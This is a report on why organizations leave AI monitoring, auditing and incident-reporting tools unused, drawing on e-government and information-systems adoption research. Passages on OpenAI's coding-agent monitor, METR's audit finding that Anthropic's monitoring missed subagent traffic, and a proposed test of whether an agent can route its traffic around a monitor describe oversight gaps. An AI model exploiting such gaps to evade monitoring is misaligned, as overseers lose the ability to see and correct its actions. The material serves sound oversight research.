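# Why available AI safety and oversight tools go unused inside organizations

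## What does it mean for a safety tool to go unused?

AI safety and oversight tools are the software, procedures and reporting channels an organization uses to monitor, check and learn from the AI it builds or runs. Many are available, meaning an organization could use them now because they are free, on sale, already in its possession, or built by its own engineers. Yet organizations often don't use them. Some never acquire the tool, some acquire it and leave it switched off, and some run it for months while nobody looks at the results. Governments had a similar problem when they put services online and few people used them. Information systems researchers, who study how organizations use computers, have documented the same problem with other kinds of software inside companies.

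### Monitoring, audits and incident reports

Monitoring means watching what an AI system does, either live or later through its logs, to catch harmful or unintended behaviour. OpenAI runs a monitor over the AI agents that write code for its staff. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor went through tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from employees deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). Real use produced no alerts at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed the alerts.

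An audit is a structured check of an AI system or its records against stated criteria, done by insiders or outsiders. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly to check Anthropic's own monitoring. METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed every call to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

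An incident report is a record of a harm or near miss, sent to someone whose job is to learn from it or act on it. OpenAI's employees file such reports about coding agents through internal channels, and the company compared them with its monitor's alerts. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, as well as others that might have escaped notice. This is encouraging, but the comparison is OpenAI's own, and it tests the monitor only against cases that someone noticed, so it can't reveal sessions that both the employees and the monitor missed.

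### Five stages at which use can fail

Five things have to happen before a tool prevents any harm. First, a vendor, an open-source project or the organization's own engineers have to offer it. Second, the organization has to acquire it, which may only involve a download for free software, but an outside audit requires signing a contract and giving the auditor access. Third, staff have to switch it on where the risk lies. Fourth, somebody has to read its output. Finally, somebody with the authority to act on that output has to do so by stopping the agent, withdrawing its access, repairing the fault, or deciding on good grounds that the alert was a false alarm.

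An organization can easily mistake running a monitor in the wrong place for using it. Anthropic ran a monitor, but it did not cover agents outside Claude Code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists other ways monitoring can miss activity: a developer may exempt some traffic, the rules that sort traffic may accidentally send high-risk activity to a weaker monitor, or the records may be incomplete. The paper also proposes testing whether an agent can cause its own traffic to bypass the monitor.

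The question here is coverage, the share of an organization's AI activity that a tool actually watches or checks. High coverage by volume can be misleading, because a monitor could watch 95% of sessions and still miss most of the important activity if it skipped the 5% in which agents could change live systems.

Audits and incident reporting can fail at the same points. An audit may cover a harmless chatbot but not an agent with access to the payroll. The people who see things go wrong may not know there is a reporting form on the company intranet, or their reports may go to an inbox that nobody is assigned to check.

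Research on innovation gives some reason to examine the later stages of adoption. Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread divides adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on company use of AI, reads Rogers as placing most failures in implementation and confirmation, after the organization has decided to adopt the innovation.

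A hypothetical example shows how the losses build up. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems and a suitable monitor is available for each. The company puts monitors on 60% of the systems, and 70% of those monitors cover the risky activity. Staff read the alerts from half of the monitors that cover it, and 80% of the monitors whose alerts they read lead to action when something is wrong.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Share that gets through | Systems left |
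|---|---|---|
| Monitor offered | 100% | 100 |
| Monitor acquired | 60% | 60 |
| Switched on where the risk lies | 70% | 42 |
| Alerts read | 50% | 21 |
| Action taken | 80% | 16.8 |

Each share applies only to the systems that passed the previous stage, so the shares multiply: 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16.8. Although no single rate in the table looks disastrous, only about 17 systems have working protection, and that assumes the monitors recognize harmful behaviour. Counting every system that has a monitor would give 60.

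The example also shows that fixing the stage with the largest loss may not help the most. The largest loss is at acquisition, where 40 of the 100 systems drop out, but putting a monitor on every system, with the other rates unchanged, would raise the number protected to only 28. Reading the alerts from every monitor that covers the risk would raise it to about 34 without buying anything. Even 28 is probably too high, because the staff already leave half the monitors unread and would have more of them to read.

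### The assimilation gap

*The illusory diffusion of innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) defines the assimilation gap as the difference between how acquisitions and deployments of a technology accumulate over time across a population of potential adopters. If A(t) is the share of organizations that have acquired the technology by time t, and D(t) is the share that have deployed it, then the gap at that time is A(t) − D(t). The gap stays small when organizations deploy the technology soon after acquiring it, and widens when they deploy it late or never.

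Fichman and Kemerer derived a general measure of the gap from the distance between the curves. They added techniques for judging whether the gaps of two technologies really differ and whether a gap is large enough to matter. They then applied the measure and these techniques to three technologies that software departments had been buying: relational databases, which store information in linked tables; fourth-generation languages, which let programmers state what they want in fewer lines than older languages need; and computer-aided software engineering (CASE), which is software for designing, documenting and partly generating other software. All three had a significant gap, which was moderate for the databases and the languages and very pronounced for CASE.

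*Promise and Problems* (Howard and Rai, 1993) reports similar evidence on CASE from a survey mailed to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States. The departments that responded had bought CASE very widely but rarely put it to everyday use. They used diagramming aids the most and reverse-engineering tools, which reconstruct a design from existing code, the least. A department that said it had CASE might therefore have used it only to draw charts.

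Fichman and Kemerer name two features that predispose a technology to a wide gap. One is increasing returns to adoption, where the technology becomes more valuable as more organizations use it. The other is a knowledge barrier, where using the technology well takes learning that a vendor cannot supply with the product. Kemerer (1992) described how this barrier works for CASE. The first projects with a new tool cost more than later ones, and probably more than projects done the old way, so a firm may give up before it sees any net benefit. Knowledge barriers plausibly matter for AI monitors, which must be fitted to the organization's own agents and risks. Increasing returns seem more relevant to incident reporting, because organizations can learn more from a shared collection of reports as more of them contribute to it.

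Some of the gap between buying a tool and using it may be delay. *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap* (Mithani and Ravichandran, 2010) distinguishes firms that buy a technology because they have a use for it from firms that buy it because others have. In the paper's simulation, imitation widens the gap at first, but the gap later narrows as knowledge spreads through the population and the early imitators learn to use what they own. The gap peaks later for complex technologies and sooner for those with a clear advantage over what they replace. A simulation can show only that this pattern is possible, but many AI safety tools are new, and a wide gap in their first years might close on its own.

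The gap between adopting a tool and using it might also persist. Trudel, Marsan and colleagues (2017), in *Ceiling effect in EMR system assimilation*, studied electronic medical records in three Canadian family practices, starting from the observation that adoption of these systems had clearly grown while physicians' progress in using them had stalled. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026), a review of 15 years of experience with large stores of raw company data, describes organizations that adopted platforms faster than they could develop the skills and processes to use them. It attributes this to investment decisions that put buying the platform ahead of building the ability to run it.

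### Why counts of purchases and policies overstate use

Purchases are easy to count because they leave invoices, vendors publicize them, and a manager can report them in a questionnaire without asking anyone else. For the same reasons, they are a poor measure of whether a tool is used. Fichman and Kemerer warn against concluding from sales data that a technology will inevitably be widely used, and recommend recording the date of deployment instead of, or alongside, the date of acquisition.

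The same error can occur with policies, because a written rule that staff must monitor their AI systems doesn't show that they do so. *Nexus between policy and practice in institutionalization of clinical information systems*, a study of tertiary hospitals in Malawi, found a persistent gap between daily practice and national digital health policies, even though the policies set clear priorities. Its interviews and observations pointed to limited coordination, overlapping mandates among the responsible bodies and weak enforcement. Hospitals in Malawi differ greatly from AI companies, but anyone who judged these hospitals' practice by the national policies would have been wrong.

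Counting deployments can overstate how much a tool is used. Swanson's *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* reviews definitions of technology assimilation and objects that the leading ones stop at full-scale deployment, with little attention to what happens in use. One definition in the review comes closer to measuring coverage, because it takes the proportion of an organization's software projects in which staff use the tool. Swanson describes assimilation as learning, in which people first experiment with a technology and work out what it is good for, then settle into routines, and eventually hardly notice it. That is a success for most software, but it carries a risk for a monitor, since people who attend only to the alerts have stopped asking what the monitor fails to detect.

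A better measure would start from records of what people and systems did. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes measuring companies' AI adoption from the signals their systems produce in operation, and treats the event log as the authoritative record of an organization's behaviour. This approach suits monitors well because a log can show which agents a monitor watched, when somebody opened an alert and what that person did next. Those are the last three rows of the invented table.

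### When non-use is reasonable

Calling every unused tool a failure assumes that the tool was worth using. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, discusses this assumption, known as pro-innovation bias. Some technologies would not benefit most of the organizations they are meant for. Abrahamson, in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argues that the processes that lead organizations to adopt efficient innovations can coexist with ones that lead them to adopt inefficient ones. Fichman lists CASE (computer-aided software engineering) among the technologies that adopters deployed sparsely or abandoned, and suggests that a large assimilation gap, where many firms acquire a technology but few deploy it, may be an early sign of this outcome. Firms that have begun to implement a tool know more about it than firms that have only read about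 it, so if they stop, it may be because they learned that the tool doesn't suit them.

An organization has good reason to leave a safety tool unused if the tool does not work, does not fit the risk, or costs more than it saves. A monitor, for example, may miss most of the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Software that checks a model for unfair treatment of loan applicants does little for a company whose AI only writes code. In ordinary cost-benefit terms, a tool is worth running when the probability of the harm, times its size, times the share the tool would prevent, exceeds the full cost of running the tool, including the hours staff spend on false alarms.

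That last test has a weakness for safety tools, because its result depends on whose losses are counted. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computer system, the company that runs the agent may bear only a small part of the loss. It can then be reasonable for the company to leave the monitor off, even when the losses to others would justify running it.

An early disappointment also doesn't settle whether a tool works. Kemerer's learning curve implies that a good tool can look like a bad one on its first project, and Fichman observes that a typical technology becomes efficient only as organizations adopt it, learn about it and invest in whatever else it needs. A wide gap could therefore mean either that the tool is poor or that it is good but people have not yet learned to use it. The organization's own records may help to tell which. Others can check its judgement if it tried a monitor, measured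 the misses and false alarms and dropped it for stated reasons, but not if it bought the monitor and forgot about it, because then it never judged the tool.

### Four candidate explanations

Research on online government services suggests four explanations for non-use without such a justification: poor usability, low trust, limited capacity and no mandate. The tools may be too hard to operate or produce too many false alarms. People may doubt a tool's results or fear what will happen if they report what they have seen. Organizations may lack the staff, skill, time, money or authority to run a tool and act on its results. And if no law, executive or platform requires anyone to use a tool, it may give way to required work.

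## What did e-government research find about services people did not use?

Governments began moving services onto the internet in the 1990s, and many expected citizens to stop using counters and the telephone voluntarily. *E-Government Services*, an encyclopedia entry by van Dijk, Ebbers and van de Wijngaert, reports that almost twenty years later citizens were still not choosing channels the way governments had expected. Researchers call the share of people who use a service, out of those who could, its take-up. They disagree about how much usability, trust, capacity and mandates each affect it.

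### The size of the gap

*Balancing Digital-By-Default with Inclusion* (Al-Muwil, Weerakkody and colleagues, 2019) reports that 97% of public services in the United Kingdom were online from 2010. By 2013, 87% of people used the internet regularly and 77% shopped online, but only 33% had obtained information from public authorities online and 22% had returned a completed form. Lack of internet access explains little of this, because at most about 38% of regular users (33 ÷ 87) had looked up information on a government site. A 2018 fact sheet put the use of online government services at about 49%, when about 75% of people shopped online.

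The European Union as a whole looked similar. Arslan, in *The Reasons of Low E-Government Take-Up in Europe*, quotes a 2010 benchmark report in which average availability of online public services was 82%, but only 42% of people aged 16 to 74 used them.

Availability counts services and take-up counts people, so the difference between those two numbers does not measure failure. Someone who had no business with the state that year appears as a non-user even though nothing went wrong. The assimilation gap avoids this problem because both of its curves describe the same organizations. The availability scores also covered only 20 basic services until 2010, 12 for citizens and 8 for businesses, according to *Diffusion and usage of public e-services in Europe* (Seri, Bianchi and Matteucci, 2013). Assessors rated each service on a scale of up to five steps, from plain information to automated delivery,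 and counted it as fully online only if it reached the fourth step, a complete transaction. National delegates negotiated how the scheme applied to their own countries, which left governments some room to improve their scores.

Nearly all government services are now available online to people dealing with their own government. *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues, 2026), the current European benchmark, is based on visits by trained testers to more than 14,000 government websites in November 2025. It gives the EU 84.6 points out of 100 for citizens' services and 88.6 for business services. Most of the missing points concern people who deal with another country's authorities. For domestic users, online availability alone scores 94.0 for citizens' services and 98.8 for business services. The OECD's digital government index has also risen by 9 percentage points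 since 2023, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but it measures the maturity of governments and does not count users.

Eurostat's *E-government services used by 72% of people in the EU* (2026) puts take-up at 71.9% for 2025, with 98.0% in Denmark, 57.7% in Italy and 24.1% in Romania. The measure is generous because it counts anyone who looked up opening hours once in twelve months as a user. Only 38.2% submitted a tax declaration online and 18.1% requested a benefit, though many of the rest presumably had no benefit to request. Eurostat began this series in 2022, so the 42% from 2010 and the 71.9% from 2025 do not form a single trend.

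### Four kinds of access

In the mid-2000s, people in the Netherlands used the internet and shopped online but largely ignored government websites. *Van Aanbod naar Vraag, Tijd voor een Perspectiefwisseling* (from supply to demand, time for a change of perspective; van Dijk and van Deursen, 2006) gives Eurostat's figures for early 2004. The last column of the table below is the third column divided by the second.

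| Country | Used the internet in the past three months | Got information from government sites | Share of internet users who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 70% | 43% | 61% |
| Denmark | 76% | 43% | 57% |
| Spain | 40% | 22% | 55% |
| Greece | 20% | 7% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 20% | 32% |
| Netherlands | 69% | 17% | 25% |

The Dutch were more than three times as likely as the Greeks to be online, but a Dutch internet user was less likely than a Greek one to consult a government site. The Dutch figure for consulting government sites may be somewhat low. The national statistics office counted 23% for all uses of government websites that year, and van Dijk and van Deursen complain that the available statistics differ widely. Even 23% would be only a third of Dutch internet users.

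van Deursen, van Dijk and Ebbers (2006), in *Why E-government usage lags behind*, looked for the causes with a model of four successive kinds of access: motivation, physical access, skills and usage. A person first has to want to use computers and the internet. Many people do not, often because they are used to the counter and reasonably satisfied with it. Next come a device and a connection, then the skills to operate them. The last kind, usage, is what people with the motivation, the equipment and the skills actually do with the services on offer. The order matters, because someone who never wanted to go online will not find out whether the forms are too hard.

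Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish operational skills (knowing which buttons to press), formal skills (finding one's way around a website), information skills (finding and judging content) and strategic skills (using that content to reach a goal). On average, young people do better at the first two, and middle-aged and older people do better at the other two. Once these older groups have learned the operational skills, they therefore get more out of government services than young people do.

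van Deursen and colleagues found problems with all four kinds of access in the Netherlands, but the most striking concerned usage. The government did not know what citizens wanted, how they used information technology or what the consequences were for them. Its targets help to explain how it could build so much without knowing. A programme from 1998 set the goal of offering a quarter of services electronically by 2002, which officials could reach, and largely did reach, without gaining a single user. Some services succeeded anyway, above all the electronic tax return. For complicated matters, people valued the counter and the telephone because an official could confirm that they had understood the rules, and a website could not. This is a different complaint from finding the website hard to use, and redesigning the pages would not have met it.

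This evidence can't show how much of the gap each of the four kinds of access explains. Van Dijk and van Deursen's report is an inventory of existing statistics that, in their own judgement, raises more questions than it answers. Later surveys support parts of the account. Csótó (2022), in *Examining the role of the knowledge gap*, used a representative Hungarian survey from 2017 and found that people differed in how well they knew the administrative procedures themselves, which affected whether they chose the online channel. *From use to impact*, a study of Spanish data from 2023, points to computer skills, trust in technology and the quality of the connection. The Hungarian result has a counterpart at work, where an engineer may have no trouble filling in an incident form but still not know which events count as incidents.

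### What the acceptance models measure

Much research on why individuals use a technology relies on questionnaires built around the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. The model explains use by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the technology will help the person do a task better, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it will take little effort. These beliefs shape the intention to use the technology, and the intention leads to use. Ease acts in two ways, since it makes people more willing directly and also makes the technology seem more useful. In a simple version:

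intention = a × usefulness + b × ease

usefulness = c × ease + other influences

One extra point of perceived ease therefore raises intention by b + a × c. Researchers usually measure each belief by asking people how strongly they agree with several statements, such as "using this system would improve my performance", often on a seven-point scale. They then estimate a, b and c from the answers.

The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT, merged this model with seven others in 2003. Of its four main variables, performance expectancy and effort expectancy correspond roughly to usefulness and ease. Social influence is whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the technology, and facilitating conditions are the resources, knowledge and support available for using it. The first three affect the intention to use the technology, while facilitating conditions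 affect use directly. The strength of these effects depends on age, gender, experience and how voluntary the use is. Williams, Rana and Dwivedi reviewed 174 articles in *The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*.

The technology-adoption model UTAUT covers three of the four explanations for unused safety tools. Usability falls under effort expectancy, capacity under facilitating conditions, and mandates under voluntariness. UTAUT doesn't include trust, so e-government researchers have had to add it. Al-Muwil and colleagues, for example, included trust and risk in their model of British citizens.

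Most of these studies measure what people say, and few observe their behaviour. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, combined results from many tests of Davis's model and found that researchers mostly studied intention and its effect on self-reported use. They question whether that emphasis is warranted, and whether the model holds equally where use is compulsory. The emphasis is open to doubt because a respondent typically reports beliefs, intention and past use in one sitting, so a generally favourable attitude can raise all the answers together and make the beliefs look like causes. People also misremember how often they used something, and they form their intentions before meeting obstacles such as a lost password or a form that rejects their address.

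Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, reviewed studies of the model that also measured actual use. They found that intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with actual use, while beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. This matters to anyone hoping to increase use through better design, because those are the beliefs a better design would change.

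Samples can also leave out the people a study is about. Al-Muwil and colleagues studied digital inclusion by surveying 510 internet users, although about 8% of the British population had never been online. *Explaining the acceptance and use of Government Internet services*, by van Dijk, Peters and Ebbers, used a representative Dutch survey from 2006, but the model fitted the answers only after the researchers modified it and dropped some variables. A model adjusted this way needs to be tested on new data. A company that asks its engineers whether they would report an incident would get evidence with the same weaknesses, and the engineers would also know which answer their employer wanted.

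### Does better supply bring more users?

Two studies that compare European countries seem to give opposite answers. Arslan's chapter uses aggregate data for 29 countries and starts from the OECD's 2009 observation that differences in take-up seemed independent of the quality and quantity of supply. Arslan looked for other determinants using t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups, and Mann–Whitney U tests, which compare their rankings. Arslan therefore assumed from the start that supply hardly matters, and these tests did not establish it.

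Pérez-Morote, Pontones-Rosa and Núñez-Chicharro (2020), in *The effects of e-government evaluation, trust and the digital divide*, studied the use of online government services in 27 countries, with data for every second year from 2010 to 2018. They used multiple regression, which estimates the link between each factor and use while holding the other factors constant. Use was higher where the services scored better in evaluations and where people trusted their government more, were richer and were better educated. According to Université Laval's summary of the study, *Les facteurs d'acceptabilité de l'utilisation des services gouvernementaux numériques*, use was not linked to the age of the population or the share living in the countryside.

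These findings conflict less than they appear to. Pérez-Morote and colleagues found that investment may raise use "but not proportionally", and Arslan describes the correlation between supply and take-up as limited. Both statements would be true if supply were necessary but soon stopped being the obstacle. The OECD's *Rethinking e-Government Services* describes supply as one of several preconditions for take-up, along with awareness and trust. Differences in timing and method may explain the remaining conflict. The OECD made its observation before the panel's first year, and a simple comparison of two groups cannot separate supply from income as a regression can. Supply also explains less of the difference between countries once nearly all of them have it. With average national availability at 94 points, supply can hardly be the main reason take-up in 2025 ranged from 24% to 98%.

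The panel does not separate voluntary use from compulsory use, according to Université Laval. Denmark made many services compulsory partway through the period, so its reluctant users count the same as its willing ones. Because Denmark is also rich, this would make the effect of income look stronger. The researchers had no country-level measure of digital skills or of trust in e-government itself, so they used education and trust in government instead.

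A later study with the same lead author gives another reason to be careful about trust. Pérez-Morote, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A Panel Data Analysis of Factors Implicating SDG16 Attainment*, turned the question around and asked whether e-government use goes with higher trust, this time in EU institutions, across 27 countries from 2010 to 2022. Leaving out the other factors, their fullest model is:

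trust(i,t) = β × use(i,t) + α(i) + γ(t) + error

The subscript i is the country and t is the year. The term α(i) accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, such as a long tradition of competent administration, and γ(t) accounts for whatever affected all the countries in a given year. Without these two terms, each additional percentage point of use was associated with about 0.25 points more trust. The figure fell to 0.05 with α(i) and to 0.03 with both terms. The researchers could not distinguish either of these smaller figures from zero. Countries with high use have higher trust, but the researchers found no sign that trust rises in a country when its use does.

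This does not refute the 2020 result, because trust is the outcome here and the survey asked about EU institutions. But Pérez-Morote and colleagues themselves list the 2020 study among the earlier work that did not separate lasting differences between countries from changes within them. The link it found between trust and use may also come from those lasting differences. If so, a campaign to raise trust would bring in fewer new users than the 2020 figures suggest.

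### What happened when Denmark made use compulsory

Denmark began gradually making the use of online public services compulsory with its digital strategy for 2011 to 2014, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *The Danish Digital Journey*. Guidance from the same agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen in Danish), *Obligatorisk digital selvbetjening i lovgivning og administration* (2026), describes two requirements. Since 2014, residents aged 15 and over have had to receive letters from public authorities in an online mailbox called Digital Post. Four laws passed between 2012 and 2015 also made online self-service compulsory in 89 areas, such as applying for a health card, and parliament has added others since.

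Registration for Denmark's Digital Post mailbox is nearly complete. In early 2026, 4,860,331 citizens were registered and 238,479 were exempt, about 4.7% of the total, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. Eurostat puts Danes' use of public authorities' websites and apps at 98.0%, the highest in the EU. Statistics Denmark attributes part of this success to compulsory self-service.

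The mandate seems to explain only part of Denmark's result, since Denmark already shared first place with Finland in 2004, ten years before Digital Post became compulsory. The Netherlands, Finland and Sweden all reached about 96% in 2025, so how much the mandate added to the Danish figure depends on how far those countries also compel people, and on what Danes would have done without it. The mandate's effect on letters is clearer. Copenhagen Economics' *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026) describes a sharp and intended fall in demand for them.

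The number of registered mailboxes also overstates how many people use Digital Post themselves. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen warns officials that some people don't use the service but sign up so that a relative can read their mail for them.

To leave Digital Post, a person must apply to the municipality, show identification and declare that they meet at least one of eight criteria. These include having a cognitive or physical disability, facing a language barrier, having no device or internet connection at home, and having practical difficulty getting an electronic identity. Until June 2023 this exemption did not cover self-service, so an exempt person might have to ask again for each task. A law then gave people exempt from the mailbox the right to use any alternative provided for in the rules on a particular service. People without the exemption who cannot manage a service have to ask the authority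 for another way, and an official decides each case.

About 5% of residents over 15 are exempt, but Digitaliseringsstyrelsen estimates that about 20% of adults have some difficulty with digitalization. Even if everyone exempt is in that group, roughly 15% of adults have some difficulty and are still subject to the mandate. In a survey by the statistics office, about 75% of people felt able to deal with the authorities digitally, 17% felt partly able, and about 9% did not feel able or had never used a public digital service. The mandate brought nearly everyone into the system without giving them the skills to use it, and many now depend on relatives, helpers or officials.

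### Where the comparison with safety tools breaks down

A citizen who completes an online form gets something for it, such as a benefit, a permit or a finished chore. The staff who run an AI monitor mostly protect other people, and the monitor may record their own mistakes. In the acceptance models, usefulness means usefulness to the user, so a safety tool has a disadvantage that better design can't remove. If use is voluntary, a safety tool will probably be used less than an equally easy government service.

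Non-use also has different consequences in the two cases. A citizen who avoids the website can usually get a passport at the counter instead, and the main loss is to the government, which pays more to serve people in person. A company that leaves an AI monitor off often has no other way to catch the same behaviour.

Monitors and incident reporting forms also differ in how often people use them. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that people use most government services only occasionally, so they get little practice, and a service may look completely different the next time. Employees are in a similar position with reporting forms, because most will rarely have anything to report. A monitor runs all day, which gives its operators a chance to learn how to use it. The e-government findings on usability should therefore apply better to reporting forms than to monitors.

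A citizen can usually decide alone whether to use a government service, whereas an organization needs several people to agree before it uses a tool. An engineer may want a monitor, but the security team has to approve access to the logs, a lawyer may worry about creating records that a court could demand, and a manager has to find the money. Suppose each of the four would agree in 80% of cases, independently. All four would agree in only 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although a survey of the engineers' intentions would suggest 80%.

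### Businesses as users

Businesses are a closer parallel than citizens to the organizations in this report, because they also have departments, budgets and lawyers. The OECD found that take-up of online government services was generally high among businesses but low among consumers, as Out-Law News reported. Much of the difference is probably because businesses use these services for tasks that are mandatory and frequent. The eight basic business services in the old European benchmark included VAT, corporate tax, social contributions, customs declarations and the submission of data to statistical offices. Firms have to do these things, most of them repeatedly, and can pay an accountant to do them. Public agencies can also be required to use a service, as they are with the UK's register of government algorithms. High take-up of required services is therefore weak evidence of how an organization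 will treat a tool that nobody requires.

Denmark's mandate to use Digital Post covers firms as well as citizens. The Agency for Digital Government reports that 81% of the citizens it asked were satisfied with the system, but only 60% of the firms. The mandate evidently keeps dissatisfied organizations using the system, which is relevant to tools whose benefits go mainly to others.

Seri and colleagues studied what drives the supply of e-government services and their use by citizens and businesses. They included electronic procurement, in which public bodies buy and firms bid online. Broadband and higher education mattered for most types of service and for both groups of users, and an agile public sector free of corruption also helped. This suggests that capacity limits organizations as well as individuals. The evidence is weak, though, because the figures on procurement supply covered only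 2010, and a comparison of countries in a single year can't show what caused what. National averages also don't measure disagreements inside a firm.

Denmark's approach to electronic invoicing falls between choice and compulsion. Under new rules, the country automatically enrols businesses in its invoicing network unless they opt out, and from July 2026 bookkeeping systems produce electronic invoices by default, according to the trade site VATupdate. They must also check whether a customer can receive an electronic invoice and prompt the sender to use one, although Denmark has not imposed a strict mandate, according to Fiscal Requirements, another trade site.

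With a default of this kind, staff don't have to agree to switch the tool on, and anyone who objects has to persuade colleagues to turn it off. The makers of AI agent software could also ship monitoring switched on. But a firm that sends an invoice wants to be paid, and its customer has a reason to open it. Nobody has a comparable reason to open a monitor's alerts, so they might go unread even if the monitor is running.

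## How widely are AI monitoring, auditing and reporting tools used?

Evidence on how much organizations use AI safety tools comes from questionnaires, published company documents, and interviews with people who build AI, and the results vary widely. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 48% of organizations said they monitored their AI systems in operation. Of the nearly 3,000 companies in the dataset behind Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), 12.4% disclosed a policy for human oversight of their AI. Both figures could be right, because the first measures reported monitoring and the second measures disclosed policies.

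### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest evidence concerns responsible AI, an umbrella term for work on concerns such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry do this work. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases by keyword, and searched collections from other fields, where they read only the first 300 results of each query. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that reported empirical work with industry practitioners, which excluded papers that only built or tested a tool.

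Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, a method called contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore rests almost entirely on what practitioners told researchers. An experiment could give a tool to randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest, but two experiments are too few to establish what makes people use these tools.

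The review's main finding about tools is that practitioners came to know and use them more over time. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about responsible AI toolkits, which are software or written guidance for checking a model's fairness, explainability or other risks. Companies made little use of free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Researchers often had to introduce the tool during the study, and many participants had never heard of it. In studies from 2023 onwards, many participants already used such tools and had adapted them to their own work, and some used them to audit products. Teams had also begun to keep internal databases of failures that users reported, which is a form of incident reporting.

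Much of the early non-use arose before anyone had decided whether to acquire a tool, partly because some people had never heard of the tools. The older picture of organizations knowingly leaving good tools unused was therefore only partly right even then, and it fits the later studies less well. Those studies describe organizations that have, at least in places, got past the decision to acquire tools, so any remaining failures are more likely to occur in how people use the tools and what they do with the results. Deng and colleagues cite several studies, some of them recent, in which practitioners misread what a tool showed them.

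Interview studies could overstate how common tool use is, because people who agree to an hour's interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If 10% of practitioners used a toolkit, and users were five times as likely as non-users to agree to an interview, users would make up 36% of the people interviewed (0.1 × 5 ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9)).

A constant bias of this kind would raise the figures in every year but wouldn't by itself create an upward trend. But recruitment may have changed. The review describes organizations creating specialist posts, such as responsible AI engineers and AI ethics specialists, and researchers who interview people in those posts will find more use of the tools. The questions changed too, since early studies often asked for opinions on an unfamiliar tool and later ones asked what people already used.

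One study in the review avoids the problem of a changing sample because it draws on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. However, this is evidence about attitudes, and people can consider AI ethics important without using any tools for it.

The upward trend is probably real, because many separate research teams report it and earlier researchers had trouble finding any users, but its size is unknown. The review cites five studies for its statement that practitioners now use open-source toolkits in their daily work. All nine reviewers had published papers that qualified for inclusion, and five work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company makes one of the toolkits. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

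The evidence also covers some tools much better than others. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers should study next. Checking a credit model with Fairlearn before release is quite different from monitoring thousands of coding agents all day, so greater use of the first kind of tool is weak evidence about use of the second.

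### What companies disclose

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied 2,972 companies in 11 sectors through their public documents, so the data doesn't depend on who accepts an interview. They chose companies by the sector's exposure to AI risks and then by market value and number of employees. A language model read each company's documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies, and filled in a questionnaire only where they gave explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to the results. The last column of the table below is calculated from the percentages, except for the figure of 836 companies with an impact assessment, which the report gives.

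| What the company discloses | Share | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,299 |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% | 1,189 |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organization | 15.4% | 458 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 369 |
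| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 68 |

Far fewer companies report measures in daily operations than at the level of strategy. Only 2.7% have a register of their AI models, and an organization without one can hardly know what share of its models it monitors. Outside audits appear even rarer. About 9% of companies said they had controls against bias, and 2% of that group, or about five companies, named a third-party audit as one of them.

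Part of this fall reflects what companies choose to publish. Companies publish a strategy for investors, but they may have no reason to mention an internal document such as a model register, and some reason to keep it from competitors. The method also tends to undercount because it records ambiguous statements as insufficient information. On the other hand, a company may have a written policy that nobody follows. The share of companies in which people actually oversee the AI could therefore be higher or lower than the 12.4% figure for human oversight.

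Summaries of the data tend to treat companies that don't report a practice as companies that don't have it. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026) states that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessment, but the underlying report found only that they do not report conducting one. Fowler directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, so even people close to the data can make this mistake.

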